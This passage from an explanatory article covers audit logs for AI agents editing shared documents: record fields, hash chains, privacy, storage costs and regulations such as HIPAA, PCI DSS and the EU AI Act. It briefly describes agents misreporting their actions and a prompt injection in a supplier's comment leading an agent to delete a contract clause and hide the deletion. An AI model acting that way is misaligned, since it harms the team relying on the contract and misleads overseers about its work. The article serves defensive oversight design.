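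Smaller projects cover some of the missing fields. The tool agentdiff adds a digital signature to each record. *Predicate Specification*, a draft from May 2026, describes a record of which instructions governed the agent and whether a person approved the result.

| Field | NIST's AU-3 | PROV | SARC tuple | Agent Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Only as an associated identity | `actedOnBehalfOf` | Start of the chain | No |
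| Agent and version | Only as an associated identity | Agent, without a standard version field | Planner and executor | Tool and model |
| Run | No | Activity | In the surrounding log | Link to conversation |
| Grant | No | No | Shared authority | No |
| Credential | No | No | No | No |
| Object and revisions | Object only | Entities | In the surrounding log | File, lines and revision |
| Source of instruction | No | `used` | Separate labels on imported data | Link to conversation |
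| Approver | No | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | No |
| Outcome | Yes | No dedicated field | Results of rule checks | No |

### What colleagues should see

Ana's colleagues don't need all eleven fields in the version history. They need enough to understand an edit, undo it and find someone to ask:

```
Drafting agent, for Ben    Tue 14:07    clause 9 deleted
Part of a run with 5 edits    Not reviewed
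```

The run should be a link that shows all five edits together. The revisions are already there, because the version history consists of them.

Credential identifiers, network addresses, refused attempts and the details of grants belong only in the audit log. So does the list of what the agent read. If Ana asked an agent to draft a contract and it opened the salary file, even the file's title could reveal something to colleagues who aren't allowed to see it. Git AI makes a similar division for code. It keeps line ranges in the repository but, according to its guide, redacts the sessions and stores them outside Git.

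A code repository may also need to name an author for legal reasons. The Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags* tells contributors to name the person who made the substantive creative choices as the author, even if an AI tool drafted a function. The guidance cites a March 2025 US appeals court ruling that only natural persons can be authors under copyright law. A repository can follow this guidance and still record which agent generated the code, as long as it uses separate fields for the author and the agent.

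### Who writes the record

The agent must not write the only record of its actions. It may crash after deleting the clause but before logging the deletion. It may also misreport what it did, as Wijk and colleagues found in some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. And if the supplier's comment can persuade the agent to delete a clause, a longer comment might persuade it to leave the deletion out of its report.

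Oswal and Cadeddu make a similar objection to safety checks inside an agent's own process, because whatever breaks the agent can break the checks too. They identify the agent by the connection it used and ignore any name it supplies in the request.

No single system has all the facts. The workspace can record the credential, the operation, the revisions, the time and the outcome. The authorization server has the grant. Only the software that runs the agent can record the chat message, the instructions and the documents that the model received. This software should write its part automatically at each step, rather than let the model decide what to include, and send it to storage that the agent can't change. Git AI's hooks write records automatically at each step, but anyone with sufficient access to a repository can rewrite the Git notes that store them.

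Auditors can use the run's name to connect these partial records and compare them. If the workspace recorded an edit under token-7f3a that the agent's software never logged, someone may have used the token elsewhere.

### Chaining the records

An administrator with access to the log could change Ben's name to Ana's after the fact. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The logging software computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it:

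h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, || means joining the two pieces of data, and H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. The first record uses an agreed starting value, h_0.

Suppose a run has five records, r_1 to r_5, and someone edits r_2. The edited record no longer matches h_2. If the person recalculates h_2 to hide the edit, h_3 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the chain. A computer can recalculate all of these hashes in a fraction of a second, so the chain protects the log only if somebody else holds a copy of a later hash. If the team's auditor received h_5 on Tuesday evening, anyone who edited r_2 on Friday and recalculated the chain would produce an h_5 that differs from the auditor's copy.

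The hash function matters too. Agent Trace's examples use Murmur3 to recognise code that has moved within a file. Murmur3 finds matching data quickly, but it isn't designed to stop someone from deliberately creating a different text with the same hash.

Oswal and Cadeddu sign each record as well and let customers check an exported copy with an independent tool. They acknowledge that an operator who controls both the database and the signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone with an earlier export would notice.

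Removing records from the end is harder to detect than changing one in the middle, because r_1 to r_3 still form a valid chain without r_4 and r_5. The export therefore has to state which period it covers and whether it is complete. Oswal and Cadeddu report that they got this wrong at first. Their software now marks an export as incomplete whenever it can't determine whether the export is complete.

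The chain can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent used Ana's token and the workspace recorded `user=ana`, the chain preserves the wrong name. The chain also can't reveal an edit that no system logged.

### When a document supplied the instruction

The supplier's comment may have been a prompt injection, which is text in a document or message that makes an agent follow an outsider's instructions. The names in the record wouldn't reveal this, but the list of what the agent read includes comment-204 and labels it as the supplier's. Besanson suggests also using such labels before an action. A rule could allow a high-stakes action only if the agent bases it solely on trusted sources, and otherwise stop it or ask a person. For the supplier contract, any agent that has read a supplier's comment might need a team member's confirmation before deleting a clause.

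But the list shows only that the agent read the comment, not that the comment caused the deletion. Ben had asked for a shorter contract, so the agent might have cut the clause anyway. The team could test this by running the same version of the agent ten times with the comment and ten times without it. If the agent deleted the clause in nine of the runs with the comment and one of the runs without it, the comment probably caused the deletion. The team needs the old contract, the instructions and the model version to run this test, and can't repeat it exactly once the provider withdraws the model.

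### Harm without a decisive step

In the earlier example, the formatting agent moved a clause into an appendix that the drafting agent later deleted. Complete records help the team prevent a repeat, even though they can't settle who was at fault. The team can follow the revisions to see that the formatting agent's change made the later deletion harmful, and it could then tell agents not to remove an appendix that contains binding terms.

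Long chains of agents create a related problem that Besanson calls attribution dilution. Every action has a named agent, but after several handovers a reader can no longer see how the action relates to the original request. Besanson proposes storing the log as a tree, with each agent's work below the request that caused it, and keeping the original records instead of a summary such as "the agent decided X". The paper does not solve one attack, in which someone who can influence when agents call other agents could lengthen the chain to make it harder to follow.

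### Workers' privacy, confidential text and storage

A detailed log of agents' actions also records the behavior of the people who use them. It shows when each person starts work, how often they ask the agent for help and which colleagues reject their changes. In its discussion of AU-3, NIST warns that audit trails can reveal personal information, especially if they record inputs or the times at which people use a system. An employer that introduced a log to trace faulty edits could also use it to judge employees' performance.

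An audit log can also expose confidential text. If the log copied every deleted sentence, a person with access to it could read contracts they aren't allowed to open in the workspace. For actions that nobody has yet classified, Oswal and Cadeddu store only the names of the parameters, and their table has no column that could hold a value. The log then shows that an agent supplied a "recipient" and an "amount", but not their values.

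The record above uses references for the same reason. It contains "r17" and "r18" instead of the clause, so a reader needs permission to open the contract to see the text. But the references become useless if someone permanently deletes the old revisions. Storing a hash of the text doesn't always hide it. If the deleted text was a payment period, a reader could hash "30 days", "60 days" and "90 days" and see which one matches.

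Companies can reduce the risk to workers by limiting who may search the log, recording each search and deleting old entries on a fixed schedule. But a short schedule that protects Ben can also delete entries investigators need, because the team may not notice a missing clause until it tries to cancel an order a year later.

Records are cheap to store, but transcripts cost more. A record like the one above takes up about one kilobyte, so the 90 edits that the six agents made in a week need 90 kilobytes. If each of their 18 runs has a transcript of a million tokens, at roughly four bytes per token, the transcripts need 72 megabytes, or 800 times as much. At that rate, one team needs less than four gigabytes a year, but a company with 10,000 such teams needs about 37 terabytes. The company could keep the records for years and the transcripts for a few months. If it stored a hash of each transcript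 in the record, it could still check whether a copy found later matched the original.

### What the rules require

The rules that apply to logs mostly predate AI agents, and they differ in how clearly they cover them.

The 2003 security rule under HIPAA, the US law on health information, requires a unique name or number to identify and track each user, and mechanisms that record activity in systems with electronic health data. It defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access and does not mention AI agents. If a hospital's staff all worked through one agent account, the hospital would find it hard to show that it tracked each user, unless another log identified them.

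PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard, which companies accept by contract. Version 4.0.1, from June 2024, allows shared accounts and credentials only as an exception. Management must approve the use, it may last only as long as necessary, and the company must be able to attribute every action to an individual user. A permanent key shared by six agents would be hard to justify under these conditions. The standard also requires companies to keep audit logs for at least 12 months.

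Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates, and companies must generally keep them for at least six months. The article doesn't require a requester or agent identifier for every action, but for remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified a result. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). An agent that shortens supplier contracts would probably not count as high-risk, whereas one that screens job applicants would.

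In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre has also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that the paper named five areas of focus but gave no guidance on implementation, so companies can't yet use it as a checklist.

Voluntary guidance increasingly recommends that each agent have a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent can't pass on. In its January 2026 framework for agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wants companies to extend identity management to agents so that they can track each one and establish who is accountable for it. China's internet regulator has called for a central register where people can look up an agent's developer and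 declared capabilities. Such guidance still leaves companies to decide what happens when an agent keeps working after the person who authorised it has logged off. Its credentials could expire, pass to another person or require a new approval, and the grant field in the audit record would have to show which of these happened.
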